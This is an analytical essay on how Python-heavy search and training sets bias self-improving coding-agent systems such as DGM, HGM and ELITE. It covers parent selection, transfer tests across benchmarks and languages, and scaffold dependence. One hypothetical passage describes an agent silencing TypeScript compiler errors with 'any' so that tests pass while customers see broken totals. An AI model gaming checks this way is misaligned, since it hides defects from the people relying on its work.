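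Staged testing can also change an agent's weight as a parent when the stages have different task mixes. DGM's parent formula takes one score per agent, although some agents have attempted 60 tasks and others 200. An agent that resolves 60% of Django tasks, 30% of Sphinx tasks and 50% of Astropy tasks would score 47.5% on the first 60 tasks, where Sphinx has a large share, and about 55% on all 200. If the formula uses the latest score, the agent's weight would rise by more than 40% between the two stages without any change to its code.

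Darzi and colleagues make the decision even earlier, before the edited agent has run on any task. At the start of each search, they measured 96 edits on a fixed set of 16 tasks, running each edited agent four times. They used the results to fit a formula that predicts an edit's value from its parent's score and eight numbers derived from the edit's text. The formula then stayed the same for all 24 rounds. This saves a lot of testing, but 16 tasks then determine which kinds of edit look promising. If 10% of the full set were TypeScript tasks, a random draw of 16 would contain one or two of them on average, and quite often none.

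Task scores may have less influence on the outcome than this suggests. ELITE, which Ren and colleagues built to search without task scores, proposes several changes to the same parent, writes the code for each, inspects the results and combines the parts that fit together. Simple automatic checks then confirm that the new agent runs. The starting agent resolved 60.0% of the 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. ELITE raised this to 85.6%, while DGM reached 86.7% and HGM 88.3%, a difference of one or two tasks. Most of the improvement in that experiment evidently did not require selection by score, so a skewed score could distort less of it. The model's own biases about what a coding agent needs could still introduce a skew, and no choice of search set would correct that.

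### When failures redirect the search

The weights in the score stay fixed throughout a search, but the failures available to the proposer change. As an agent gets better at the common tasks, fewer of its remaining failures come from them, so the neglected group gets more attention even though the task set is the same.

A larger constructed set of 90 Python tasks and 10 TypeScript tasks shows the size of this effect. The agent starts by solving half of the Python tasks and 20% of the TypeScript tasks, which leaves 45 Python failures and 8 TypeScript failures. TypeScript therefore makes up 10% of the tasks but 15% of the failures. If the agent improves to 90% on Python and stays at 20% on TypeScript, 9 Python failures remain, and TypeScript makes up 8 of the 17 failures, or 47%. Nearly half of the proposals would then start from a TypeScript log.

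The same mechanism makes a harmful change more likely to be repaired. In the 54/6 set, TypeScript accounts for 10% of the failures before change C and about 16% afterwards, because C creates new TypeScript failures and removes some Python ones. However, five out of six proposals would still concern Python.

This works only if the search set contains some tasks from the neglected group, since a group with no tasks never produces a failure, and if the agent solves nearly all the common tasks while there are still rounds left. DGM's score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50% over 80 rounds. If both groups in the constructed set start at 20% and only Python rises to 50%, the TypeScript share of failures goes from 10% to 15%. About ten of the 80 proposals would start from a TypeScript failure, and the rounds would run out before the share reached 47%.

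Unsolvable tasks can stop the process early. If a fifth of the Python tasks have faulty tests that reject correct solutions, the agent cannot score above 80% on Python. At least 18 Python failures then remain, and TypeScript's share of the failures stops rising at 31%. The proposer would spend much of the later search on Python tasks that no change could fix.

Even when the proposer works on the right failures, its changes have to pass selection, which uses the original task weights. A change that adds 30 points on TypeScript adds only 3 points to the total score, whether TypeScript accounts for a tenth of the failures or half of them. DGM's formula for choosing parents makes this worse at high scores, where its first factor levels off. If the agent solves 90% of the Python tasks and 20% of the TypeScript tasks, its score is 83%. Change B would raise the score to 86% but increase the agent's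 weight as a parent by less than 1%.

The correction is therefore most useful in a long search when nearly all the common tasks are solvable and the rare group has more than a few tasks. It also helps more when the acceptance rule, like DGM's, accepts changes with small or invisible gains. It is unreliable in a short search that always builds on the top scorer.

### Self-modification as a Python task

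There is a serious argument for giving these systems a Python-heavy search set. DGM's own code is in Python, so an agent that gets better at Python should write better changes to itself, and those changes could eventually help with every language.

In the weighted sum, the target mix for self-modification is 100% Python, so changes A and C are each worth 5 points and change B is worth nothing. The 54/6 set is a reasonable guide to which agent should write the next change, but a poor guide to which agent to give a developer whose workload is half TypeScript, because for that developer B is worth 15 points and C is worth −12.5.

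Zhang and colleagues have evidence that better agents make better changes. In one experiment, they had the original agent write every modification, so that improvements never fed back. The best agent reached 39.0% on SWE-bench, compared with 50.0% for normal DGM. Only 32.5% of the new agents in this experiment could still edit code, compared with 51.3% in the normal run.

However, the feedback was about as valuable when most of the tasks were in other languages. On Polyglot, where about a fifth of the search tasks were in Python, DGM reached 28.0% without feedback and 38.0% with it, a benefit of 10 points compared with 11 on the all-Python benchmark. One comparison on each benchmark isn't conclusive, and the Polyglot agents used a stronger model for modifying themselves than for solving the tasks. But the results don't suggest that a search set must be mostly Python for self-modification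 to improve.

Benchmark scores also predict the ability to self-improve less well than the argument requires. Wang and colleagues found that an agent's own score correlated only weakly with its descendants' performance, on both SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot. All of Verified is in Python, so a mismatch of languages cannot explain the weak correlation there. But they judged descendants by their scores on the same benchmark, so a lineage that had become excellent at Python and useless at TypeScript would still count as a success on Verified.

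The looseness may be partly because the two jobs differ even when both are in Python. SWE-bench Verified consists mostly of small bug fixes in large, established projects. The first two modifications that Zhang and colleagues print for their best SWE-bench agent add new features to a small code base, each with a new test file. An agent could become very good at finding errors in Django without getting better at designing tools for itself.

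*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same first author as DGM's, calls the reliance on shared skills a "limiting assumption". It gives the example of an agent that learns to write better poems, which would not make it better at modifying its own code. TypeScript projects are much closer to Python than poetry is, so they probably exercise many of the same skills, such as reading an unfamiliar code base and checking a change. The paper's system lets the agent rewrite the procedure that produces its modifications, which is fixed in DGM. A procedure improved through practice on reviewing papers and designing goals for robots also helped produce better agents for grading mathematics. Agents can therefore get better at self-modification by practising on tasks other than Python benchmarks.

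A more skilled self-modifier also doesn't automatically help the TypeScript developer. It may be able to write a better tool for multi-file projects, but the next round still tests that tool on 54 Python tasks and 6 TypeScript tasks. If the tool raises the TypeScript resolve rate by 30 points and lowers the Python rate by 4, the overall score falls by 0.6 points, even though the developer would have gained 13.

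## How a Python-heavy set shapes tools, prompts and training data

Developers tuned coding agents to Python tasks by hand before anyone automated the search. Within about a year of SWE-bench's release in October 2023, the best score on SWE-bench Lite rose from 3% to 43%. In *SWE-bench Multimodal*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) then tried to run the leading open-source agents on JavaScript projects. Their results are dated and come from agents designed by people, but they show in detail how selection on Python tasks can shape an agent's code.

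### Agents that failed on JavaScript

The new benchmark had 619 tasks from 17 JavaScript projects, including mapping libraries and toolkits for web pages. Yang and colleagues set aside 102 tasks for adapting the agents and kept 517 for the final test. They chose the four best open-source systems on the SWE-bench leaderboard.

Three of these, Agentless, AutoCodeRover and Moatless, followed a fixed procedure that located the faulty code and then repaired it. For the first step, they relied on a parser that turned source files into syntax trees and listed their classes and functions. This suits a bug that is in one Python function. The fourth system, SWE-agent, gave the model a command shell and a file editor and let it decide where to look.

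AutoCodeRover's search tools depended on Python-specific analysis and on prior knowledge of the repositories in SWE-bench. Moatless built a search index modelled on Python's classes, and its developer had not finished a JavaScript version. The team left both out of the test because adapting either would have meant rebuilding much of it.

At first, Agentless resolved none of the 102 development tasks. Swapping its Python parser for a JavaScript one didn't help, because the rest of its search code relied on features of the syntax tree specific to Python. The team spent 15 hours writing a compatible parser and also rewrote the prompts, but the adapted version still did badly in the final test.

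| System | Resolved with GPT-4o | Resolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, original tools | 12.0% | 12.2% |
| SWE-agent with JavaScript syntax checks | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| SWE-agent with syntax checks and a web browser | 12.2% | 11.4% |
| Agentless with the new parser | 3.1% | 6.2% |
| Simple retrieval of files by matching words | 6.0% | 5.0% |

A scaffold can hide an ability that the model has. In one task from the interface library Grommet, the bug was in the `Tab` component, which is defined as an arrow function, a compact JavaScript notation. Agentless's search step looked for Python-style definitions and missed the component, so the repair step wrote a whole new `Tab`. When given the raw code, GPT-4o picked out the right component.

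The team also measured how well the agents chose which files to edit, using the F1 score, which reaches 1 when an agent picks exactly the right files. Agentless scored 0.142 and SWE-agent 0.367. The task was hard partly because 28% of the reference patches edited several types of file, such as TypeScript and CSS. SWE-bench patches edit only Python files, so one parser is enough for them.

On Python, the ranking was reversed. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) lists leaderboard results on SWE-bench Verified in which, with GPT-4o, Agentless resolved 38.8% of tasks and SWE-agent resolved 23.0%. The versions may differ from those in the JavaScript test, but the reversal is large. An acceptance rule that used only Verified would have kept Agentless and discarded SWE-agent.

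That could still have been the right decision for many developers. Agentless leads by 15.8 points on Python and trails by 8.9 on JavaScript, so SWE-agent has the higher average only if JavaScript tasks like these make up more than 64% of the target mix. The threshold is high partly because the JavaScript tasks were hard for every system. They usually included images and had longer patches than SWE-bench tasks, so language alone doesn't explain the low scores.

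SWE-agent also had a Python-specific part, a check for syntax errors in the model's edits, but adding a JavaScript equivalent brought no gain. A tool for one language does the most damage when the agent can't proceed without it. Agentless couldn't reach the repair step without its parser, while SWE-agent could work without its syntax check.

### A language-neutral agent from 2026

In SWE-agent, the model reads the shell's output and issues the next command, an approach that *Kozuchi Agent* (Bahrami, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) describes as standard. The paper's own agent, from Fujitsu, adds more structure. It works through eight phases, including reproducing the bug, writing a test that exposes it, locating the faulty code, fixing it and verifying the patch. Its tools can trace which lines run and find a function's callers, and they edit a line only if it contains the expected text.

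Kozuchi makes eight attempts at each task, and each attempt produces a patch and its own tests. The agent then runs every attempt's tests against the other attempts' patches and submits the patch with the best results. This procedure needs a way to run tests in each language, but not a Python syntax tree.

Using Qwen3.5-27B on both benchmarks, Kozuchi resolved 374 of the 500 Python tasks in Verified (74.8%) and 41 of the 128 Java tasks in Multi-SWE-bench (32.0%). The benchmarks differ in difficulty, so the 43-point gap doesn't measure how much the agent's design favors Python. Kozuchi ranked 12th of 135 systems on the Python benchmark and fourth of 42 on the Java one, so most other systems also scored low on the Java tasks.

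One project, the log-processing program Logstash, accounts for 38 of the Java tasks. Kozuchi solved none of them, and 32 were not solved by any listed competitor. Without Logstash, Kozuchi's Java score would be 41 of 90, or 46%.

The agent worked in much the same way in Python and Java. Each phase's share of the messages differed by less than five percentage points, and the median task took 490 model calls in Python and 529 in Java. But the Java runs had failures that the Python runs did not, such as tests that returned no results. Bahrami and colleagues therefore claim that the scaffold transfers between languages, but they do not claim "equal language fluency".

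Even the claim about the scaffold needs some caution. The paper says that the agent was unchanged for Java, but it lists preparing tools for Java among one team's contributions. "Language-agnostic" may therefore mean a common procedure with some language-specific parts. Bahrami and colleagues also did not remove the phases or tools one at a time, so their results can't show which ones helped in Java.

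### The changes DGM discovered

Zhang and colleagues provide a more direct record for an automated search by printing the code changes that led from DGM's starting agent to the best agent in each run.

| Change | SWE-bench run | Polyglot run | Tied to a language or kind of task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| View a range of lines | Yes | Yes | No |
| Replace one exact piece of text | Yes | Yes | No |
| Insert text at a given line, undo an edit | No | Yes | No |
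| Summarise old messages when the model's input is full | Yes | No | No |
| Make up to three attempts and choose one | Yes | Yes | Needs tests that the agent can run |
| Reject patches that change only test files | Yes | No | Expects Python file names or a top-level test folder |
| Extract details from test output | No | Yes | Has specific rules for Python, JavaScript and Rust |

Most of these changes would be useful in any language, and the better editing tool may account for much of the gain. Zhang and colleagues compare two agents from the SWE-bench run that both received finer editing tools. One kept the command for overwriting a file, added options for editing lines or words, and scored 23.3%. The other replaced that command with exact text replacement and scored 40.5%. The agents may have differed in other ways. Exact text replacement is not specific to Python, which fits the finding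 that each run's best agent also beat the starting agent on the other benchmark.

The check for test-only patches is narrower. It counts a file as a test if its path starts with `tests/` or `test_`, or ends with `_test.py`. Django and Sphinx, which supplied the first 60 search tasks, keep their tests in a top-level `tests` folder. SymPy and scikit-learn keep theirs deeper in the source tree, so the check would classify many of their tests as ordinary code. It would also misclassify a TypeScript test at `src/cart.test.ts`.

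DGM's own repository also has a top-level `tests` folder, so the rule may have come from there rather than from Django. Either way, the harm is probably small because the agent loses only a safeguard against one kind of useless patch.

The best SWE-bench agent's prompt also still refers to "a Python code repository". The phrase was in the starting agent's prompt, and DGM kept it when rewriting the surrounding text because it was true of every SWE-bench task. The starting agent for Polyglot mentioned only "a code repository" and already had a table of test commands for different languages. So some of the difference between the final agents existed before the search began.

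Including a language in the search set doesn't guarantee that the search will build good support for it. The Polyglot run produced code that reads test output and passes the details to the next attempt. This code has specific rules for Python, JavaScript and Rust, but for C++, Go and Java it counts words such as "PASS" and "FAIL" in the output, although Java had more of the 50 second-stage tasks than any other language.

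The agent would have a more serious problem with TypeScript. The printed code looks up the test command for the project's language in a table, and if it finds no entry, it runs no tests and records the attempt as a failure. Polyglot has no TypeScript tasks, so the table probably has no TypeScript entry. If so, the agent would make three attempts, tell the model before each retry that the earlier attempts had failed, and submit the last one even if the first was correct. A developer could fix this with one line, but no Polyglot task would have prompted DGM to add it.

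### A TypeScript change across several packages

None of DGM's changes in the table finds a function's callers, checks types or runs a build. An agent would need these abilities in the following example. Suppose an online shop keeps three packages in one repository. The `shared` package defines an `Order` type whose `total` field is a number, and the `api` and `web` packages both use that type. To support orders in several currencies, as requested in an issue, the agent has to change `total` to an object with an amount and a currency code.

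| Step | In a one-file Python fix? | In a typical multi-file Python change? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the definition of `Order` | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Edit the definition | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Find the code in `api` and `web` that uses `total` | No | Yes |
| 4. Rebuild `shared` so that the other packages see the new type | No | No |
| 5. Run the compiler on every package and read the errors | No | No |
| 6. Edit the callers until no errors remain | No | Partly, without the compiler |
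| 7. Build the website and the server | No | No |
| 8. Run the tests of all three packages | Partly, often with one test command | Partly |

A one-file Python fix covers the first two steps and part of the last. Adding multi-file Python tasks to the search set would give the system practice in finding and editing callers, but usually not in compiling or building, though some Python projects use type checkers or compiled extensions.

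Text search is an unreliable way to find the callers. A search for `total` also finds unrelated totals, and a search for `Order` misses code that uses an order without naming its type, since TypeScript can infer types. The compiler is more reliable because it reports most places where the new type doesn't fit.

However, if an agent skips step 4, the compiler can miss errors. If `api` reads the type from the compiled output of `shared`, the compiler will check `api` against the old definition until someone rebuilds `shared`. It will report no errors, even though every calculation in `api` still treats the value as a number. An agent that has practised only on Python has had no reason to learn that an error-free result can be out of date.

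In step 6, the agent can make the error disappear without repairing it by marking a value as `any`, which turns off type checking for that value. The tests may not catch this, because some TypeScript test tools remove the types without checking them and run the remaining JavaScript. If the tests in `web` never display a price, they can pass while customers see a broken total.

DGM's best SWE-bench agent would choose among its attempts by running regression tests, which check that existing features still work. It could therefore prefer an attempt that compiles badly over one that compiles cleanly but fails an outdated test. It would also run the tests up to four times, once for each attempt and once for its final choice. These runs might take seconds in a small Python project, but they could take much longer in a TypeScript project that needs a build before each one.

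The underlying model may still handle all eight steps well, because it has probably seen many TypeScript projects in training and can run the compiler through the shell. But a search on one-file Python tasks would not penalise a change to the scaffold that made the agent skip step 4.

### The languages of the training tasks

Systems that change a model's weights need tasks for training as well as for scoring, and most of the early collections with runnable tests are in Python. SWE-Gym has about 2,400 tasks from 11 repositories, and SWE-smith has 50,137 tasks from 128 repositories. The original SWE-rebench is also in Python, but its 2026 successor, SWE-rebench V2, extends automatic collection to other languages.

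SWE-smith creates its tasks by breaking working code. Most of its methods either use a language model to add a bug or rewrite a function, or alter the code's syntax tree automatically. Yang and colleagues call the process "Python-centric" because it depends on Python's own syntax-tree library, although they expect the strategy to work in other languages. They excluded the 12 repositories used in the SWE-bench benchmark.

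The tasks are also small. Three of the five methods change only one function or class, and they produced 37,701 tasks, or 75% of the collection. The median bug changes five lines. Another 20% of the tasks combine several such bugs from the same files or modules. The developers also discarded bugs that made the tests run for more than two minutes, a limit that a large TypeScript project could exceed just by compiling and building.

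Yang and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 8,686 of the tasks, then trained a weaker model, Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, to imitate 5,016 of the successful attempts. Qwen's score on Verified rose by 33.4 points to 40.2%.

Keeping only successful attempts changes the mix again. In a separate test, the stronger model solved 58.6% of easy tasks, 41.0% of medium ones and 17.0% of hard ones. With equal numbers of tasks at each level, half of the successful attempts would come from easy tasks and 15% from hard ones. A language that the stronger model handles badly would also be underrepresented. If the model solved 60% of Python tasks and 20% of TypeScript tasks, a set with 10% TypeScript tasks would produce less than 4% TypeScript training examples.

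This kind of training removes failures from the data, whereas in DGM a group with many failures supplies more of the proposed changes. The effect on scores may not be large, though. Yang and colleagues trained models on four sets of 500 successful attempts, from easy to hard, and the models' scores on Verified showed no clear trend.

Researchers can add further bias when they choose training tasks. Yang and colleagues compared four ways of creating bugs. They trained a smaller model on the tasks from each and tested it on Verified. Bugs that undo real pull requests gave the best score, 9.2%, which the team expected because these tasks are the most similar to SWE-bench. Rewritten functions came second with 8.8%, a difference within the margin of error. The team then used all tasks of these two kinds to collect more training examples. Choosing training data by its effect on Verified makes sense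 if the goal is a higher Verified score, but it favours data that resembles small Python fixes.

Training data can also change how a model works without much effect on its score. One version of the smaller model was trained on tasks with issues written by a language model, and another on tasks that showed one of the tests instead of an issue. The first version tried to reproduce the bug in 379 of Verified's 500 tasks, and the second did so in only 127. Yet they scored 7.7% and 7.3%, a difference well within the margin of error. If reproducing bugs matters more in another kind of project, Verified scores would give little warning that the second version does it less often.

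A clean test of the effect of language would train one copy of a model on Python examples and another on the same number of TypeScript examples, then test both copies in both languages. Zhang and colleagues ran DGM on Python tasks alone and tested the result in other languages, but that search changed only the scaffold. *SWE-smith* varies the repositories and keeps the language fixed. With the number of training examples held at 700, models did better on Verified when the examples came from more repositories. The gain was roughly logarithmic between 4 and 100 repositories, so each doubling brought a similar improvement.

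In another experiment, Yang and colleagues trained their 32B model on 700 extra examples from a single repository, SymPy. Its score on 22 later SymPy tasks rose from 33.3% to 42.4%, a gain of about two tasks, while its general performance fell only slightly. This suggests that a model can specialise in one project without losing much on others, but the other projects tested were all in Python. The loss could be larger in TypeScript, where fewer of the habits learned from SymPy would apply.

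## Tests of whether improvements carry over to other languages and benchmarks

A transfer test runs a finished agent on a kind of task that was missing from its search set. For DGM, Zhang and colleagues tested the best agent from the SWE-bench run on Polyglot and the best agent from the Polyglot run on SWE-bench.

### DGM's benchmarks swapped

| Agent | Polyglot, 225 tasks | SWE-bench, 200 tasks |
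|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 14.2% | 20.0% |
| Best agent from the SWE-bench run | 28.9% | 50.0% |
| Best agent from the Polyglot run | 30.7% | 24.5% |

Practice on Python alone appeared to help on Polyglot nearly as much as practice on all six languages. The agent from the SWE-bench run solved 65 of the 225 exercises, and the agent from the Polyglot run solved 69. The benefit was much smaller in the other direction. The Polyglot agent solved nine more of the 200 SWE-bench tasks than the starting agent, while the SWE-bench agent solved 60 more. A difference of nine tasks is about one standard error, if the results of the Polyglot agent and the starting agent are independent.

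Zhang and colleagues take these results as a sign that DGM acquires general skills, but the transfer tests changed the language model as well as the benchmark. DGM scored its agents with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the SWE-bench run and with o3-mini in the Polyglot run. The starting scores in the table show that each transfer test used the benchmark's usual model. (With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the starting agent solves 32.0% of Polyglot.) The SWE-bench agent was therefore tested on Polyglot with o3-mini, and the Polyglot agent was tested on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

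The paper also reports tests that changed only the model. These tests and the swap cover most of the combinations. The table shows gains over the starting agent in percentage points, with a dash where the paper gives no result.

| Agent | Model in the test | Gain on SWE-bench | Gain on Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the SWE-bench run | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +30.0 | – |
| From the SWE-bench run | o3-mini | +10.0 | +14.7 |
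| From the Polyglot run | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +4.5 | +1.3 |
| From the Polyglot run | o3-mini | – | +16.5 |

With o3-mini, the SWE-bench agent gained more on Polyglot than on the tasks it had practised on. With Claude, the Polyglot agent gained 4.5 points on SWE-bench but only 1.3 on Polyglot. Differences between programming languages therefore probably explain little of the weak transfer from Polyglot to SWE-bench. Most of the Polyglot agent's improvements seem to have made up for weaknesses of o3-mini that Claude didn't share. The same improvements raised the Polyglot score of a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by only 1.2 points.

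The 14.7-point gain on Polyglot from Python practice comes from a test with o3-mini. It shows that better editing tools and repeated attempts can help a weak model in languages that the search never used, but not that a stronger model would gain as much. The combination missing from the first row would be the most useful one to test here.

### New tasks with the same mix

An agent can do worse on a new benchmark because it has adapted to the individual tasks in its search set. Testing the agent on fresh tasks with the same mix of languages can show how large this effect is.

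DGM's Polyglot run gives a rough estimate of how much improvement carries over to tasks outside the search. On the 50 tasks that guided the search, the number solved rose from 7 (14.0%) to 19 (38.0%), a gain of 24 points. On the full benchmark of 225 tasks, it rose from 32 to 69. If the agents solved as many of the 50 search tasks in the full test as in the first, they went from 25 to 50 of the other 175, a gain of 14 points. Almost all of those 175 tasks had played no part in the search.

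Some of this shrinkage is due to luck, because the agent that scores highest in a search usually does so partly by chance. The rest may come from changes that suit particular exercises. Neither cause involves a difference in languages, because the 50 tasks were a random sample of the benchmark. A study that compares search scores only with scores on another benchmark would count this loss as poor transfer.

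In *Group-Evolving Agents*, Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the search tasks separate from the test tasks. Their system, GEA, takes two parent agents at a time and lets each learn from the other's failures and code changes. In the Polyglot experiment, it evolved agents on ten tasks, then took those that solved more than 40% and tested them on another 50 tasks. GEA reached 88.3%, compared with 68.3% for a version of DGM that produced a similar number of agents.

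The paper calls the larger set an out-of-distribution test. It contains new tasks, but they come from the same benchmark and probably have a similar mix of languages, since Weng and colleagues follow DGM's procedure. DGM's task lists for the two stages both cover all six languages, and they overlap slightly, since both include the Python version of the exercise "dominoes".

The reported scores of 88.3% and 68.3% probably include the ten search tasks, because they match 53 and 41 tasks out of 60 and are impossible in one run on 50 tasks. Even if GEA's agent solved all ten, it would still have solved 43 of the other 50, or 86%. This is good evidence that ten tasks can guide a search to an agent that works on other tasks of the same kind, but it provides little evidence about how the agent would perform in a language that the ten tasks leave out.

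Weng and colleagues also ran GEA on SWE-bench Verified, first on a 50-task sample and then, for the best agents, on the full benchmark. The final score was 71.0%. If the sample was the mini version that DGM used, which has only Django and Sphinx tasks, the full benchmark adds ten other Python projects. But the overall score doesn't show whether the agent did worse on those projects. The 56.7% given for DGM also can't be a share of the full benchmark's 500 tasks. It matches 34 out of 60, so the two scores may come from different task sets.

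### A search on Python exercises alone

Zhang and colleagues tested composition bias most directly. They ran DGM on only the Python tasks in Polyglot and compared the result with the normal run on all six languages. This raised Python's share of the search tasks from a fifth to 100% without changing the benchmark or the type of task.

The agent from the Python-only run did slightly better on Python and worse on the other languages than the agent from the normal run. It still did much better in those languages than the starting agent, and also beat Aider, a coding assistant that human developers had tuned on Polyglot for over a year. The paper describes the Python-only agent's scores in the unseen languages as comparable to the normal agent's. The paper shows the sizes of these differences only in a chart.

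Both changes are in the direction that composition bias predicts. Together they are stronger evidence than either change alone, because an unlucky search or a smaller set of tasks would tend to make the agent worse at everything. The experiment also suggests that most of the improvement did not depend on the language, at least for short exercises.

The differences could still be due to chance. In three full repeats of the Polyglot run, DGM averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of about 3.3 points, even if both used the same task mix. Scores for one language vary more because they are based on fewer tasks. The 50-task search list has ten Python tasks, so solving one more of them raises the Python score on that list by ten points.

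Transfer was probably easier here than it would be in practice. The starting agent already had test commands, so a Python-only search did not have to discover them, and o1's prompt may still have listed the other languages. Seven of the 40 non-Python tasks in the 50-task list also repeat an exercise from DGM's Python search tasks, but this overlap may not matter much because DGM stores tools rather than solutions.

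The experiment also can't show whether a Python-only search on single-file exercises loses the ability to build and check a project with several packages, because no task in any of the six languages requires it. The small loss in this experiment is therefore at best a lower bound on the loss for the developer in the opening example.

### ELITE: combining changes without task scores

Ren and colleagues provide the largest set of transfer results, from their comparison of ELITE with DGM and HGM.

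In each round of ELITE, a language model reads the current agent's source code and a short history of earlier changes. It proposes seven improvements, each addressing a specific limitation in the code. The system adds each improvement to a separate copy of the current agent, producing seven new agents. Scripts check that each new agent compiles, can load its tools and has changed only permitted files.

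The model then reads a summary of every change that passed and picks one to three that seem to work well together. After reading their full code, it decides which parts to keep, rejecting any that overlap, conflict, add needless complexity or are incomplete. It writes the chosen parts into a fresh copy of the parent as one design. If this merged agent passes a second set of checks, including short trials of its tools and main steps, it replaces the parent. ELITE runs this process ten times without using benchmark results.

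One example shows why merging can be better than picking a single winner. One of the seven agents had a shell tool that reported exit codes, which indicate whether a command failed. Another agent's tool could read very long output. Ren and colleagues tested both tools with a command that printed 100,000 lines and then failed. The first tool timed out, and the second returned every line but no exit code. The merged tool returned both the output and the exit code, an improvement that doesn't depend on the project's programming language.

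For DGM and HGM, the search set was the 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a quarter of them in Python. After each search, Ren and colleagues froze the final agent and ran it on the same 60 tasks, on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and on 50 from Polyglot. They did this with two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.7-Plus. The table gives the starting agents' scores and the gains in percentage points.

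| Model | Agent | SWE-bench Pro | Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek | DGM | +26.7 | −0.7 | −1.3 |
| DeepSeek | HGM | +28.3 | +1.3 | +0.7 |
| DeepSeek | ELITE | +25.6 | +9.3 | +5.3 |
| Qwen | Starting agent | 33.3% | 48.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen | DGM | +16.7 | +6.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen | HGM | +15.0 | +6.0 | +8.0 |
| Qwen | ELITE | +12.3 | +8.7 | +11.3 |

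With DeepSeek, DGM and HGM gained more than 26 points on the tasks used to guide their self-improvement and almost nothing on other tasks. ELITE gained nearly as much on SWE-bench Pro, and its gains were about a third as large on SWE-bench Verified and a fifth as large on Polyglot.

The DeepSeek results are averages of three complete searches, and the difference between the systems is larger than the variation between searches. ELITE's three agents scored between 72% and 74% on Verified, while the six agents from DGM and HGM scored between 62% and 68%. On Polyglot, the ranges were 68–72% and 62–66%. But every agent was tested on the same 50 tasks in each set, so repeating the search doesn't show how the ranking would change with other tasks.

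Improvements carried over better with Qwen. HGM's gains of 6 and 8 points come to three and four extra tasks, and ELITE beat it by less than two tasks on each set. DGM and HGM each had only one run with Qwen, so their results are less certain. Still, the 60 search tasks were the same for both models, so the mix of tasks alone can't explain why HGM's gains carried over with Qwen but not with the other model.

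### Why the gains on SWE-bench Pro stayed there

The DeepSeek results look like a clear reason not to guide a search by task scores. One explanation is that DGM and HGM adapted to the 60 tasks, which were used both to guide their searches and to grade the finished agents. Ren and colleagues ran the finished agents on these tasks again, so a lucky score during the search would not by itself raise the final result, but a tool that happened to suit the tasks would. The tool could also suit one project, since a quarter of the tasks come from Tutanota.

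A bias towards certain languages explains the results less well. Verified is all Python and Polyglot is 80% other languages, yet DGM and HGM made almost no progress on either. The search set was also mixed and mostly non-Python, so the results don't show that Python practice fails to help with TypeScript. If anything, Verified tests whether practice mostly in other languages helps with Python.

Polyglot could provide a better test of the effect of language. Of its 50 tasks, 26 are in languages that the search set contained (Python, Go and JavaScript) and 24 are in languages that it lacked (Java, Rust and C++). If the search set's composition biases the improvements, gains should be larger on the first group. Ren and colleagues report one total for all six languages, but anyone with the results for each task could compare the two groups without running another agent. With about 25 tasks in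 each group, the comparison would detect only a large difference.

Some variants of the experiment test the role of scores more directly. In one, ELITE produced seven agents as usual, but then ran them all on 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks and kept the best one instead of merging their changes. The final agent scored higher on Pro than the full version of ELITE (91.7% vs. 85.6%), but lower on Verified (70.0% vs. 73.3%) and Polyglot (62.0% vs. 69.3%).

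Results from the variants that used no scores weaken this apparent evidence that scores harm transfer. The table gives these variants' gains over the DeepSeek starting agent.

| Variant | Uses task scores? | Searches | Pro | Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best of seven by score | Yes | 1 | +31.7 | +6.0 | −2.0 |
| Keep the one a language model prefers | No | 1 | +23.3 | +4.0 | 0.0 |
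| Keep the winner of paired comparisons by a language model | No | 1 | +25.0 | +8.0 | −18.0 |
| Make one change per round | No | 1 | +21.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Merge from three changes instead of seven | No | 3 | +22.8 | +3.3 | −2.7 |

The first two rows differ only in how the system picks one of the seven agents. Picking by score instead of by a language model's preference solved one more task on Verified and one fewer on Polyglot. With a single search for each method, these results are no evidence of a difference. The full version of ELITE did better than both on the transfer sets, but it also merges changes, so it may have done better because of merging rather than because it ignores scores.

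The last two rows are stronger evidence against the idea that DGM and HGM failed to transfer because they used benchmark scores. Neither variant in these rows used benchmark results, so neither could have been fitted to the 60 tasks through scores. Yet both gained more than 20 points on SWE-bench Pro and little or nothing on the other sets. The last row is also an average of three searches, so a single unlucky run can't explain its result.

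A simpler explanation is that SWE-bench Pro had more room for improvement with this starting agent, and almost any sensible change seems to have helped. In one ELITE run, the first successful round produced seven agents with different changes. Before any selection, six of them scored between 76.7% and 83.3% on the 60 Pro tasks, up from 60.0% for their parent.

The starting tools may be the reason. The editor showed only the first 10,000 characters of a file and could change an existing file only by overwriting all of it. These limits are a serious handicap in a large project but matter little in a short exercise. This could explain the low gains on Polyglot, but it explains the low gains on Verified less well, because Django and Sphinx also have long files. The agents could also read and edit files through the shell, so the size of the handicap would depend on how well the model used the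 shell.

The size and type of tasks in the mix can also bias results, as language can. SWE-bench Pro excludes small edits, while Verified and Polyglot consist mainly of small fixes and short exercises. A search on Pro can show a large gain from tools that help with large edits, but a developer who mostly makes small fixes would see little of that gain. The same change to the system could therefore score very differently on the three benchmarks without being overfitted to any one task.

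The paired-comparison variant shows that a gain on one benchmark can be badly misleading. Its agent reached 85.0% on SWE-bench Pro and improved by four tasks on Verified, but it solved nine fewer Polyglot exercises than the starting agent. Unless the run was extremely unlucky, something in the agent's tools or instructions must have suited repository work and hurt its performance on short exercises.

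### How general ELITE's improvements are

ELITE's better transfer doesn't prove that its changes suit all languages equally. In the Qwen run, the model added an automatic check for errors in files the agent creates, which the paper describes for Python and JSON. A Python-heavy score didn't prompt this addition, but a model that has read a lot of Python may think of Python first when it looks for improvements. The same run also produced a tool that finds a project's tests and builds the command to run them. Ren and colleagues checked this tool on small examples in Python, JavaScript, Go and Rust.

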